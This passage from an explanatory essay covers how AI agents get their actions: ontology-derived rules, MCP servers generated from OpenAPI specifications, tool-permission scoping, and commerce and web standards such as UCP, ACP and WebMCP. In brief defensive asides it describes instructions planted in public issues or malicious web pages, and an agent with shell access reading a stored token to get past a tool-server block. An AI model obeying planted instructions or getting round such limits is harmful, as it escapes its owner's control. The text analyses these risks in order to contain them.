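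In the discussion with Fowler, Joshi also argues that people should stay in charge of the design because writing code forces a programmer to decide where each responsibility belongs, while a reviewer sees those decisions only after someone has made them. Joshi and Fowler therefore prefer constant back-and-forth with the model to inspecting its finished work. This is the judgement of experienced programmers, and they offer no measurements to support it.

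*I built a programming language using Claude Code* describes how Claude wrote every line of a new language called Cutlet in four weeks, while its developer read none of the code and relied on automated safeguards. This is strong evidence that implementing a language now takes little human effort. It is weaker evidence about safety, because automated safeguards can check only for problems someone anticipated. A wrong answer in a hobby language is also easier to correct than hardware damage, such as a ruined camera.

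### Vocabularies written by experts

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, separates the expert's work from the model's more sharply. A human expert writes an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field, the processes they go through and the rules that apply to them. A language model then uses it to derive the agents' roles, the rules that must always hold and the code. The expert refines the ontology after seeing the system run.

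One of Sterling's examples is billing for drug tests in Arizona. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive result may have three detailed tests in 90 days, but a patient who has just relapsed may have only one a week. Suppose a patient has a detailed test on 23 March, and a cheaper test detects opioids on 26 March. If the clinic orders another detailed test that day, a billing agent still using the patient's old status would approve it, even though the relapse has changed the limit. In Sterling's system, agents can therefore only propose changes, and a central program with access to all the records checks each proposal against the rules before it takes effect.

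The model finds those rules by searching the ontology for policies and for conditions that must hold before a process can start. At the observatory, the Sun rule would be a policy, and refocusing before an exposure would be a condition. Sterling suggests that a person then follow a patient, or whatever else the system manages, through its whole life cycle and look for forbidden changes that no rule blocks.

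Sterling proves that the central program never lets a proposal break a declared rule, even if an agent is faulty or malicious. But Sterling limits this guarantee to the rules as written. If a rule doesn't match the real policy, the system will enforce it just as reliably.

Sterling has used the method in seven fields but doesn't report how long the ontologies took to write, so the saving is unknown. There is also no test of the same systems with model-written ontologies. Sterling's case for human authors rests on earlier studies, in which models were worse than people at creating ontologies, although one study found them better than novice engineers. In another study, models failed to organise well-structured gibberish. Sterling takes this to mean that models depend on people having already documented the field. Astronomy is very well documented, but the details of a particular observatory,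 such as which part of the sky its dome blocks, may not be.

### Where the savings are

AI has made a language easy to implement, at least with common tools such as ANTLR. It has also made design easier to start, since a model can produce five alternatives in a minute, but someone still has to know which one is right. Writing the checker involves both implementation and design. An AI can write the formula for the angular distance to the Sun almost at once, but it can't apply the 30-degree margin the camera needs unless someone has written that down.

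This limits how much AI help can reduce the work of building a language. The earlier break-even example assumed that AI cuts the building time from 30 days to 7.5. If design takes 10 of those 30 days, and AI saves three quarters of the other 20 but no design time, building takes 15 days. To break even, the language then has to prevent losses worth 19 days of work over two years instead of 12.

The form in which a team gives an AI its design also affects the result. In experiments by He and colleagues, the largest model had at most a 6% chance of producing a program that passed every test within five attempts when it was given class diagrams. When it was given the same designs as code skeletons that already contained every class and method, the chance rose to 76%. Many of the failures were only mismatched names or types, so the diagrams may have been more useful than the figures suggest, but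 an interpreter also fails if it calls an adapter by the wrong name.

*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a review of published studies, found that models generally handle syntax well but struggle with meaning. One remedy it describes is to have the model extract only the elements of a design and let ordinary software assemble them. For the observatory, the model could fill in a table with one row for each action, listing its arguments, units, limits and the conditions that must hold first. A conventional program would then generate the grammar and the routine checks from the table. An astronomer who doesn't program could read the whole table in a few minutes and delete `sync`.

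## Generating a tool server from an API specification

Many web services have an API specification, which is already a table of actions with their arguments and limits. A generator can turn it into a tool server in one run, with no design work and almost no programming. This removes most of B, the building time, and nearly all of nA, the time spent on adapters, from the break-even condition. But vendors write specifications for programmers, who may need any part of the service, so a specification lists everything the service can do. This is usually much more than an agent needs for its task.

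### From one operation to one tool

GitHub's specification has an operation for finding repositories, the folders in which projects keep their code. In shortened form it reads:

```
GET /search/repositories
  q       required   text
  sort    optional   stars, forks, help-wanted-issues or updated
  order   optional   asc or desc
```

Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2026), in *From REST to MCP*, describe a generator called AutoMCP that turns such specifications into tool servers. Its basic version works in five steps:

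1. It reads the file, detects which version of the OpenAPI format the file follows, and finds the service's base address.
2. It resolves references. A specification often defines a structure such as "repository" once and points to it from many operations, so the generator copies the definition into each of them. It also fixes simple faults, such as two operations with the same identifier.
3. It looks up how the service authenticates its callers and writes a settings file with a blank for each key or password. If the service uses OAuth 2.0, a standard login procedure, the generator adds a small login program.
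4. It turns each operation into a tool with a name, a description, an input schema and a handler, which is the function that sends the request.
5. It saves the result as a Python program that runs as an MCP server. A developer only has to fill in the credentials.

For the search operation, a simplified handler would look like this:

```python
@mcp.tool(description="Find GitHub repositories")
def search_repositories(q, sort=None, order=None):
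    reply = requests.get(
        BASE_URL + "/search/repositories",
        params={"q": q, "sort": sort, "order": order},
        headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + TOKEN})
    return reply.json()
```

The input schema keeps the permitted values of `sort`, so the server can reject an invalid value before it sends a request. GitHub's official server has a tool for the same operation with almost the same schema, except that it calls the first argument `query` instead of `q`.

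FastMCP, a popular Python library for building MCP servers, includes a similar converter. By default, it turns every operation in the specification into a tool named after the operation's identifier. The developer sets up authentication separately. Stainless, a company that sells such generators, warns in *Lessons from complex OpenAPI spec to MCP server conversions* that the conversion is much harder than it looks. It looks easy because both formats describe inputs in JSON Schema.

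Some of the difficulty affects which requests the server accepts. Suppose a request describes a pet that is either a cat or a dog, each with its own fields. FastMCP merges both sets of fields into one flat list, because models fill in flat lists more reliably. The merged schema then accepts a cat with a dog's fields, so the service itself has to reject the request. FastMCP also rejects any value containing `..` if the value would go into the path of a web address. Without that check, an argument meant to name one item might redirect the request to a different operation.

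### What developers leave out

Companies that build their own servers expose much less of their APIs than a generator would. From Anthropic's catalogue of official MCP servers as of July 2025, Mastouri and colleagues selected 116 whose vendors document a public web API and whose code had at least ten GitHub stars. They excluded two that create their tools from each user's settings, leaving 114 to analyse.

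Of the 114 official servers, 88.6% rely wholly or partly on the vendor's web API. Among the 87 that rely on it wholly, 92% consist of bare wrappers, which pass the model's arguments to the API and return its response with little processing. The code in a typical official server is therefore close to what a generator would write, although fewer than 5% of the servers were generated.

The researchers could compare the tools with the vendor's specification for 42 servers. Those specifications list 6,966 operations, of which the servers expose 1,013. The median server exposes 19% of its API's operations. The share falls as the API grows, from a median of 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations to 6% for those with more than 300. Only five servers expose every operation.

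Developers also leave out some kinds of operation much more often than others:

| Kind of operation | Average share exposed |
|---|---|
| Analytics | 41% |
| Reading data | 38% |
| Creating or updating data | 28% |
| Deleting data | 20% |
| User management | 11% |
| Deprecated operations | 11% |
| Settings | 10% |
| Authentication | 6% |
| Permissions | 5% |

These shares are approximate because GPT-4.1 matched tools to operations for most of the servers. In a test on ten servers that people had matched by hand, it found exactly the right operations for 78% of the tools.

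Mastouri and colleagues conclude that developers deliberately chose which operations to leave out, because random omissions would have reduced every category about equally. That seems right, but their reasons can't be determined from the figures. A developer might leave out permission settings because they are dangerous, or because few customers want an agent to change them. The table is also weak evidence that these servers are safe, since they still expose a fifth of the delete operations on average.

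### Defects in specifications

The researchers tested generation on the 42 specifications plus a random sample from public collections. They describe the combined set as 80 specifications but report results for 77. AutoMCP turned the 77 into servers with 8,890 tools in total, and the researchers tested 2,190 of them. They told Claude which tool to call and which values to use, and counted a call as successful if the service accepted the request and the intended effect followed. The test therefore measures whether the tools work, but not whether a model would choose the right one.

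In the first run, 76% of the sampled tools worked. The failures were concentrated in a few services. For 59 of the 77 APIs every sampled tool worked, while for 15 of the other 18 all or most of them failed. None of the 81 tools sampled from GitHub's API worked, and neither did any of the 151 from Stripe, a payments company. The causes fell into five classes:

| Defect in the specification | APIs | Sampled tools | Example |
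|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong authentication scheme | 8 | 416 | Apaleo, a hotel software company, omits the address that issues access tokens |
| Malformed base address | 7 | 149 | ADP, a payroll company, gives the placeholder `{{service-root}}` |
| Undocumented header or token prefix | 5 | 121 | Notion, a note-taking service, requires a version header that its specification omits |
| Operation wrongly marked as public | 2 | 24 | Notion's server demands a login for operations that its specification calls public |
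| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 4 | GitLab, a code-hosting service, declares a project's identifier as a whole number but treats it as text |

Some APIs have more than one defect, so the counts overlap. Most of these defects concern the whole service rather than one operation, so a single missing line can disable hundreds of tools. This also makes the defects easy to fix.

AutoMCP's repair step, SpecFix, targets the first three classes in the table. It opens the vendor's documentation in an automated browser and applies six fixed rules to find mismatches with the specification. One rule flags documentation that mentions authentication when the specification declares none. GPT-4.1 then checks whether each mismatch is genuine and, if so, writes the smallest correction that resolves it. An ordinary program inserts the correction and records the change.

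SpecFix found 19 of the 20 defects in those classes, and 16 of its 19 corrections were right. After repair, 94.2% of the sampled tools worked, including all those from GitHub and Stripe. The repairs also broke ten tools that had worked before, by requiring credentials that the service did not always need.

In two of the three wrong corrections, the documentation didn't give a base address, so GPT-4.1 filled in `https://api.example.com`. That did no harm, because the domain is reserved for use in examples. If the guessed address belonged to someone else, the server might send them a customer's credentials. A person should check at least the address and the authentication scheme in any repaired specification, which takes a few minutes.

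Before repair, none of the tools sampled from GitHub's API could affect anything. Once the authentication is fixed, an agent can also use the tools that delete things.

### Too many tools for the model

The GitHub specification that AutoMCP processed has 1,114 operations, so the basic generator produces 1,114 tools. The tools' descriptions normally go into the model's input before the model starts work. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a setup in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. At that rate, GitHub's tools would take up about a million tokens.

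A long list of tools can also make the model more likely to choose the wrong one. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small and now outdated models found the right tool about 10 percentage points less often with 100 tools than with 10. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports a larger drop for Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, from 67.7% accuracy with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120.

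More recent results are mixed. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of earth-science tasks, the agent scored 9.8 points lower and used 19% more tokens with the full catalogue of 170 tools than with a basic set of six, but scores did not fall steadily as the catalogue grew. The paper's explanation is that the extra tools provide similar analyses with different units or assumptions, and the agent mixes up their results. By contrast, *SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) found that giving a GPT-5.6 model ten tools instead of one made no clear difference to its costs, which in that test mostly reflected wrong answers. Ten tools are probably no problem for a current model, but these results don't show how it would perform with 1,114.

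Similar tools probably cause more trouble than a large number of unrelated ones. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) tests agents with pairs such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and with tools that are useful only later in a task, such as one for updating an event when the agent does not yet have the event's identifier. A generated server is likely to contain many similar pairs, because web APIs often have one operation that lists a collection and another that fetches a single item from it.

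AutoMCP shortens the tool list in two ways. Its filter removes the kinds of operations that official servers most often leave out: permissions, authentication, settings, user management, deprecated operations and deletions. Its grouping step merges each pair of list and fetch operations into one tool with an optional identifier. The merged tools behaved like the originals in all 232 cases the researchers tested. Together, the steps cut the median number of tools per API from 73 to 49. GitHub's list shrank by 325 tools but still had 789.

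Other systems keep the whole catalogue but show the model only part of it. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves tools as it needs them from a catalogue of 1,897. Retrieving too many tools makes it harder for the agent to choose the right one, and retrieving too few can leave out a tool it needs later. Atlassian's *MCP Compression* describes a program that runs between an agent and any MCP server and shortens the tool descriptions by 70 to 97%.

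### Descriptions that leave out the rules

A generator can only copy the descriptions it finds. Huang cites a study of 5,334 parameters from nine software libraries, each with some rule about its values. For 86.2% of the parameters, the rule appeared only in the code. In one *SPRING-5* test, the description of a tool that looks up shop orders included the rule that order numbers begin with a `#` sign. When Huang deleted that rule and its example, the cost index rose from the ideal to 17.4 times the ideal. The index is based on the number of tool calls, with each wrong answer counted as if it had used all 25 calls allowed.

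The main benchmark has 20 tools, each with one deliberate fault in its description. The weaker of two GPT-5.6 models often gave wrong answers, and 54% of those came without an error message, refusal or retry to show that anything was wrong. The faults were chosen to be hard to guess, so ordinary documentation may do less damage. But silent errors are a particular problem for a generated server, because a developer who sees it run without errors may assume that it works.

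An AI can rewrite the descriptions, but it needs evidence of how the tools behave. Given only the schema, the rewriting model closed about 1% of the gap between tool use with the faulty descriptions and ideal tool use. Given records of agents using the tools, it closed about 33%. Huang also found that the rewritten descriptions sometimes led agents to call a neighbouring tool instead of the right one, which neither the original nor the hand-written descriptions did.

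Poor tool descriptions are common even on servers that were not generated from a specification. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions; 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. When an AI filled in the missing parts, agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they took 67% more steps, and performance fell in about a sixth of the cases. Shorter descriptions that kept only the most useful parts often worked as well as the full ones.

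The names and arrangement of a tool's inputs also affect whether a model chooses it. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models on choices between tools that did the same job. When one email tool called its recipient field `recipient_id` and the other called it `to`, the models chose the `recipient_id` version 1 to 10% of the time. They also tended to prefer separate fields for a repository's owner and name over a combined field. The models ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so a model that reasons before acting might be less sensitive to such details. A generated tool takes its field names from the specification, so awkward names there could lead a model to choose a similar tool on another server.

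### A short list can still allow a lot

Generating a server from a whole specification takes almost no work, but the server limits an agent only to what the API offers. The stated set S is then everything that the service lets the account do. On GitHub, that can include deleting a repository, which is much more than an agent needs to sort bug reports.

A deliberately chosen set of tools can be much smaller than the API, as official servers show. Mastouri and colleagues report that GitHub's official server has 51 tools for an API of over 600 operations, although the specification they processed contains 1,114. Slack's has 8 tools for an API of over 200 methods.

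The number of tools is still a poor measure of an agent's authority. GitHub (2025) merged its tools for creating and updating issues into one called `issue_write`, which takes the operation as an argument, and did the same with the tools for adding, reordering and removing sub-issues. This shortened the list, but an agent could do as much as before. Retrieval and compression don't reduce authority either, because every tool in the catalogue remains available. The basic set of six tools in *EarthVerse* included a Python interpreter, so it may have allowed an agent to do more than the other 164 tools combined.

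AutoMCP's filter removes some authority, but less than its list of categories suggests. It drops an operation only if every label on it belongs to a filtered category. An operation that deletes stored data, for example, can remain because the filter keeps the "data and storage" category.

The same problem is more dangerous at the observatory. A server generated from ASCOM's telescope specification would bring back `sync` and pass on any coordinates without applying the Sun rule.

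### Choosing the operations

The most direct remedy is to start from the task and list only the operations it needs. In FastMCP, a developer can write rules that turn particular addresses into tools, then add a final rule that excludes everything else. This is safer than excluding only the dangerous operations, because any operation the developer forgets is left out. The developer still has to watch for custom functions, which FastMCP can run after the rules and which can override an exclusion.

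GitHub's official server lets users choose individual tools. An agent that only reads files and pull requests (proposed code changes) needs two tools, but the groups they belong to contain 27. According to GitHub (2025), loading three to ten of the most-used tools instead of the default groups reduces the space that tools take up in the model's input by 60 to 90%. Limiting the list for safety therefore also makes the agent cheaper to run, and may help it choose the right tool.

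A read-only filter is simpler still, because a generator can keep only the operations that use `GET`, the web's method for fetching data. The official server also has a read-only mode, which GitHub (2026) says takes priority even over an explicit request for a tool that writes. Read-only access protects records from changes, but it doesn't prevent disclosure. An agent that reads a private repository can still reveal its contents through another tool. It can also read malicious instructions that a stranger has planted in a public issue. GitHub offers a setting that reduces the risk of planted instructions by leaving out public content written by people without permission to change the repository.

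Limited credentials move the check from the tool server to the service. If an access token doesn't permit deletion, GitHub will refuse a delete request even if the generated server offers a delete tool or has a bug. With GitHub's older type of token, the official server hides the tools that the token doesn't cover. This helps the model choose a tool, but the protection still comes from the service refusing the request. GitHub (2026) explains that with the newer, fine-grained type, the server shows every tool and the API enforces the permissions.

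Permissions can be too broad for the task, though. In GitHub's list of tools, reading an automated workflow's logs and starting a workflow both require the `repo` permission. A workflow can run shell commands, so an owner who grants `repo` only to let the agent read logs has to block starting workflows in the tool server. That block fails if the agent also has a shell on the same computer, because the agent could read the token from the server's settings file and call GitHub directly.

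None of these measures limits the arguments of a permitted call, so an agent allowed to close issues can still close the wrong one. As with the Sun rule, limiting arguments requires code in the server or the interpreter.

A generator can't decide which operations to keep, because the specification doesn't describe the agent's task. AutoMCP's filter copies the average choice of other developers, who had other customers in mind. A vendor has to serve all its customers, and 73.6% of the servers that rely entirely on a web API expose all their tools with no setting to turn any off. The decision therefore falls to the person who deploys the agent, who knows the task, and the account's owner, who would suffer the damage. If they are different people, the owner should at least issue the credentials.

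A generator doesn't save the time it takes to choose which operations an agent should have. Reviewing GitHub's 1,114 operations at ten seconds each would take a person about three hours, and ten seconds is hardly enough to notice that an operation can start a workflow. Starting from the task is quicker and safer. An AI could propose the five or six operations that an agent needs to sort bug reports, and the owner could look up what each one does before approving it.

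## Adopting a shared set of actions instead of writing one

An owner who has chosen five operations from GitHub's specification has to start again for the next code-hosting service, whose operations have different names and do slightly different things. If the services agreed on one set of actions, someone would have to design it only once. The work a developer saves by adopting such a set depends on how many others use it and how much they have really agreed on.

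### How sharing divides the cost

If every agent needs its own connection to every service, the number of connections to write is the number of agents multiplied by the number of services. With a shared standard, each agent and each service needs one connection to the standard, so the total is the number of agents plus the number of services. For 10 shopping agents and 50 shops, that is 60 connections instead of 500. At two days each, the work falls from 1,000 days to 120.

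A small operation saves little by adopting a standard. An observatory with one agent and three instruments would need three connections without a standard and four with one. It saves work only where others have already built their side of the connection, as when a mount's manufacturer supplies an ASCOM driver. Similarly, a new agent needs one connection instead of 50 if the 50 shops have already adopted a standard.

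Sharing also divides the design work. If a language takes F days to design and k organisations adopt it, each contributes F/k days on average, plus the time to write its own adapters. In the earlier example, a team spent 30 days designing its own language and 24 days writing 12 adapters. With AI help, and with people still doing the design, those figures fell to 15 and 6. Suppose a shared language takes 300 days to design, because many organisations have to agree on it, and each adopter spends 5 days learning it. In the table, AI speeds up the adapters but not the negotiations or the learning, and maintenance is left out.

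| Person-days for each organisation | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Own language | 54 | 21 |
| Language shared by 5 | 89 | 71 |
| Language shared by 12 | 54 | 36 |
| Language shared by 30 | 39 | 21 |
| Language shared by 100 | 32 | 14 |

AI help raises the number of adopters needed to break even from 12 to 30, because building alone now takes less work, while reaching agreement takes as much as before. The companies that send engineers to the meetings also do most of the 300 days of work, and those that adopt later do none, so many will prefer to wait.

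### Format, description and meaning

Two shops may each offer agents a tool named `refund`. MCP fixes the format of the messages, so any agent can call either tool. An OpenAPI specification describes the operation behind each tool, with the order number as text and the amount as a number. An agent still can't tell whether an amount of 50 means 50 dollars or 50 cents, whether the money leaves at once or a clerk has to approve it, or how large a refund may be. To settle these details, the shops have to agree on what the action means.

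*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) makes a similar distinction using older terms. Syntactic interoperability requires agreement on formats and protocols, while semantic interoperability requires both sides to interpret the data the same way.

Adopting a shared set of actions saves a developer from designing an action language only if its users agree on what the actions mean. MCP and OpenAPI leave most of that design work to the team, as MCP servers generated from OpenAPI specifications show.

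The observatory already relies on ASCOM, a standard that defines what its commands do. Its command for moving a telescope does the same thing on every mount that supports it, so the designer of `point` had little left to decide. But ASCOM has no rule about the Sun. A standard can define what an action does without specifying when an agent may take it, in which case the owner still has to write the limits.

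### Health records and web pages

Health care is one of the fields that have worked with shared meanings the longest. HL7, a standards organisation, publishes FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which defines roughly 150 kinds of record, such as a patient, a laboratory result or a prescription, and standard ways to read, create and change them. Its first trial version came out in 2014. Since the end of 2022, US rules have required certified health-record software to offer a FHIR interface, a reason for adoption that most standards lack.

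FHIR mostly describes what a record contains. A prescription record has fields for the dose and the maximum dose, but the prescriber sets the values, since they depend on the drug and the patient. Another field marks the record as a proposal or an order. A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, limits an access token to certain kinds of record and to operations such as reading or creating. A token that lets an agent create prescription records generally allows both proposals and orders, so a hospital that wants its agent only to propose prescriptions has to enforce that in its own software.

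Schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling web pages that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex sponsored, added actions in 2014. A restaurant's page can include a `ReserveAction` that gives the web address for bookings and the inputs required. Millions of sites use schema.org to label products and recipes, but few programs seem to have carried out its actions. The best-known use was `SearchAction`, which Google used to show a site's own search box among its results until it withdrew the feature in 2024. The actions only describe what a program may call, so `ReserveAction` doesn't limit how many tables an agent can book.

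### Two protocols for shopping agents

Commerce has drawn the most effort lately. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists Stripe, OpenAI and Meta as the builders of the ACP standard, which defines how an agent browses a catalogue, fills a cart, checks out, passes on a payment and tracks an order.

The payment part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol limits how much an agent can spend and where. According to its *Delegate payment* document, the agent's side exchanges the buyer's card details for a token with an "allowance" that caps the amount, names the shop and checkout the token is for, and sets an expiry time. In one example, the token is good for a single payment of up to $50. If a malicious web page causes the agent to try to pay someone else, the token won't work there. This protection depends on the company that holds the token, not on the model. Adyen, a payment company that competes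 with Stripe, documents the same limits.

The allowance covers only the payment, so an agent can still buy the wrong shirt for $49 or send it to the wrong address. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol site, shops can accept or decline purchases by agent or by transaction, but this protects the shop more than the buyer.

ACP's adoption has declined. It powered Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT from September 2025. OpenAI closed that service in March 2026, by which time roughly 30 merchants had gone live, according to Lumar's *ACP*, which cites the research firm Forrester. OpenAI said it closed the service because the first version lacked flexibility, TechInformed reported, while Forrester attributed the closure to weak performance. At the time, seven large retailers, including Target and Sephora, were using ACP to show their products in ChatGPT, but buyers paid on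 the retailers' own sites, The Keyword reported. Shops can also publish a file to tell agents that they support ACP, but Lumar found no such files when it looked in October 2026.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has broader backing. Google announced it in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart as partners (Handa and Gupta, *Under the Hood*, 2026). A Tech Council decides on the core actions, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council in April, according to PPC Land (2026).

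UCP shows clearly how meaning can be separate from format. A shop defines `checkout` once and can offer it through ordinary web requests, through MCP or through a protocol for agents that talk to each other. The documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol sets out how the two sides settle on the actions they will use:

1. The shop publishes a profile that lists its capabilities, such as `checkout`, and their versions. The agent's operator publishes one too, and each request carries its address.
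2. The shop keeps only the capabilities that appear in both profiles, in the newest version that both support.
3. It drops any extension whose parent capability has gone. For example, a discount extension disappears if the two sides have no checkout or cart in common.

An owner could use this to limit what an agent can do. A profile without `checkout` should let the agent search but not buy. The limit holds only if the shop follows the rules and code outside the model sets the profile's address, because an agent that could write its own requests might point to a profile that includes `checkout`. UCP's designers meant the procedure to ensure compatibility, so any such limit is a side effect.

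An optional extension limits payment more tightly than ACP does, if both sides support it. The extension ties the buyer's authorisation to a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the exact checkout. If the buyer approves one suitcase at $265.50, the agent can't use that approval for two suitcases or a different price. This helps only if the buyer looks at the cart before approving it.

UCP's adoption is hard to judge. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* says millions of merchants support the standard, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining UCP*, put the number of adopting sites at just 26 in September. Shopify may be counting every shop its platform could connect. If the lower figure is close to correct, most of the N + M saving is still to come.

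### WebMCP leaves the meaning to each site

WebMCP standardises much less than these protocols, though it is often listed with them. Engineers at Google and Microsoft proposed it so that a web page can offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. *WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, requires each tool to have a name of at most 128 characters, a description and a function to run. An input schema is optional. Each site decides which tools to offer and what they do, so two shops can have entirely different versions of `refund`.

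The draft limits agents very little. A site can label a tool as read-only, but the label is a hint, and the browser doesn't check that the tool changes nothing. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that sites ask the user to confirm sensitive actions such as purchases, but each site decides whether to do so.

Chrome began a public trial of WebMCP with version 149, and *Intent to Experiment* lists version 157 as the estimated general release. By August, pages had registered tools about 172 million times through WebMCP's JavaScript interface and about 20,000 times through labels on ordinary forms. Dominic Farolino of Google reported these counts in *Incubation* (2026), the record of a review by the World Wide Web Consortium's Technical Architecture Group (W3C TAG). A page probably registers its tools again each time someone opens it, so the number of sites must be far smaller.

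Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, argued in the same discussion that nobody could define all the actions in advance. Shopify already has a growing list of tools, including ones that search the catalogue, manage orders and look up store policies. Weiss expects other shops to need somewhat different tools, and sites outside commerce to need very different ones. Weiss could see a future standard for the most common actions. A member of the review group had heard that people were working on standard tool descriptions, with e-commerce as a good place to start. Sites would then agree on what the actions mean after they had begun using them.

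### Compiling a vocabulary into tools

A community that has written down its concepts may already have much of what a tool server needs. In Sterling's method, an expert writes an ontology for each system. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) instead start from existing ontologies in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*. They use chemistry ontologies from a large knowledge graph called The World Avatar, along with a general ontology of units. They had a language model turn these into Python functions and then into MCP tools, on top of a hand-written library for routine work such as saving files.

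The ontology's formal rules become checks inside the tools. For example, `create_temperature` looks up the permitted units and checks the value and unit before recording anything. If a call breaks a rule, the tool returns an explanation, and the agent tries again. Comments in the ontology, such as advice on naming, become instructions to the model and don't block anything. Agents can add to the graph only through these tools.

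The researchers tested the system on 30 papers about making metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules. An agent read each paper and recorded the recipe, the chemicals and the product. Its overall F1 was 0.826. It made no false entries for chemicals but found only 58% of the chemicals it should have recorded. When the researchers switched off the checks and their error messages, the score for recipe steps fell substantially, mostly because the agent left more steps incomplete. A vocabulary with checks therefore helped the agent do the task, in addition to keeping bad entries out.

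This is encouraging for anyone whose field has a good ontology, though the test covers only one subject. Zhou and colleagues didn't test changing the ontology and regenerating the tools, which is when a compiled server should save the most work. The agent also only wrote records. A chemistry ontology may require a temperature to have a unit, but it won't contain the maximum safe temperature for a particular laboratory's oven. If the same tools controlled the oven, someone at that laboratory would have to add the limit.

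### Translation as an alternative

Marro and Torr argue that language models make much of this standardising unnecessary. A model can read two interfaces, work out which fields correspond and write code that converts one to the other. It can also operate a website that has no interface for programs. They call the result universal interoperability, and they expect it to reduce weeks of engineering to a few prompts.

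The arithmetic partly supports them. Translation still requires N × M connections, but each one takes less time to write. If an AI can write a connection in an hour, the 500 connections between 10 agents and 50 shops take about 63 eight-hour days, roughly half the 120 days that a standard would take by hand. The same AI could write the 60 connections to a standard in 7.5 days, so a standard would still save time, but the saving would be 55 days instead of the 880 it saves when connections are written by hand. That may not be enough to justify years of negotiation.

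Having agents operate websites directly is a weaker substitute. In the W3C discussion, Idan Levin cited a benchmark from Levin's own company in which agents that did this used 5 to 10 times as many tokens and took 4 to 5 times as long as agents with WebMCP tools.

Marro and Torr warn that a model may invent a correspondence between fields or leave out an important one, and that this can corrupt the data without raising an error. They also consider the objection that reliable exchange needs formal ontologies. They reply that standards develop slowly and ontologies take rare expertise, so developers should use established ontologies where they can and let models fill the gaps.

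But even a perfect translation between interfaces doesn't set limits on what an agent may do. If one shop caps refunds at $100 and another has no cap, an agent can't learn from the translation which rule its owner wants.

Marro and Torr would add limits separately, with signed documents that list what each agent may call and a checker that tests every action against them. That could work well for permitting whole operations. A document that allows "refunds up to $50" at 50 shops is harder to enforce, because the checker needs to be told which operation at each shop counts as a refund and what unit its amount is in. Either the shops would have to agree on this, or someone would have to work it out for each shop. An AI could do that work, but any mistake it made would make the limit itself wrong.

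### Extensions, thin standards and slow committees

Designers of a standard have to decide how much to include. Shops differ in their loyalty schemes, delivery rules and returns, so a set of actions common to all of them will lack something that each one needs. FHIR's designers aimed to include what most existing systems supported and left the rest to extensions. UCP follows a similar plan. Its documentation still lists the detailed specifications for hotels and restaurants as "coming soon".

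A standard with few actions makes an agent easier to confine, since the agent can't misuse an action that doesn't exist. When people need actions the standard lacks, any company can publish UCP extensions under its own web domain without asking the Tech Council. If each of the 50 shops adds one extension and all 10 agents want to use every one, developers again have to build 500 connections for those features. Someone also has to decide whether each extension is safe, because UCP's naming rules prove which company controls an extension but not that the company deserves trust. But an extension stays inactive until the agent's side declares it too, so an owner who does nothing gets only the core.

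Competing standards also reduce the saving. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advised merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because probably none will. Six days later, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported another, which also involves Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. If every agent and shop in the example supported three standards, they would need 180 connections. That is still far fewer than 500, but a small shop would have to check three sets of rules.

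Agreeing on a shared set of actions also takes time. In late June 2026, WebMCP's proposers asked W3C's privacy and security groups for reviews by 1 August. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the privacy group had not officially responded by 20 August, and the security work was still under way. At the end of October, the architecture group still had no final position. Mozilla was interested, but the team behind WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, opposed the proposal. Part of the delay came from disagreement over how to label the verdict, and part came from serious questions, including whether sites would build functions that only agents can see, which would make it harder for a person to know what an agent can do.

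A developer can add limits without waiting for a committee to agree on them. The observatory can keep ASCOM's definition of a telescope movement and run its own Sun check before each one, and a shop can cap refunds in the same way. These checks still apply if the standard later adds a looser rule.

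## Measuring whether a model can write the language

Whether a team builds, generates or adopts an action language, the agent's model has to write correct programs in it. In the earlier cost example, a language that caused one program in ten to go wrong lost half the review time it saved. A team can measure that failure rate before it writes any adapters.

### Two pass rates

Measuring whether a model can write the language requires a set of tasks in plain English and two checks on each program the model writes. The language's own parser or compiler checks the syntax. The semantic check tests whether the program does what the task requires, usually by running it and comparing the outcome with one a person has approved.

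Suppose an astronomer asks for fifty 300-second exposures of M101, and the model writes:

```
point 14.05h +54.35d
focus
expose 50s x300
```

The parser accepts this program, the Sun rule permits it, and the total exposure time is right. But the astronomer gets 300 short exposures instead of 50 long ones, and the short ones may be too short to record the galaxy's faint outer arms. A semantic check could catch the mistake by running the program with simulated adapters, which log each action instead of carrying it out. Comparing the program's text with a reference program would work less well, because it would reject a correct program with a value written differently, such as `14.050h`.

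The two pass rates belong in separate columns because the failures have different consequences. When the parser rejects a program, nothing moves, and the model can read the error and try again. A program that is valid but wrong gives no error, and the astronomer may not notice until morning. Confinement doesn't help, since 300 short exposures are as harmless to the telescope as 50 long ones. If every correct program also passes the syntax check, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

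1 − (semantic pass rate ÷ syntax pass rate)

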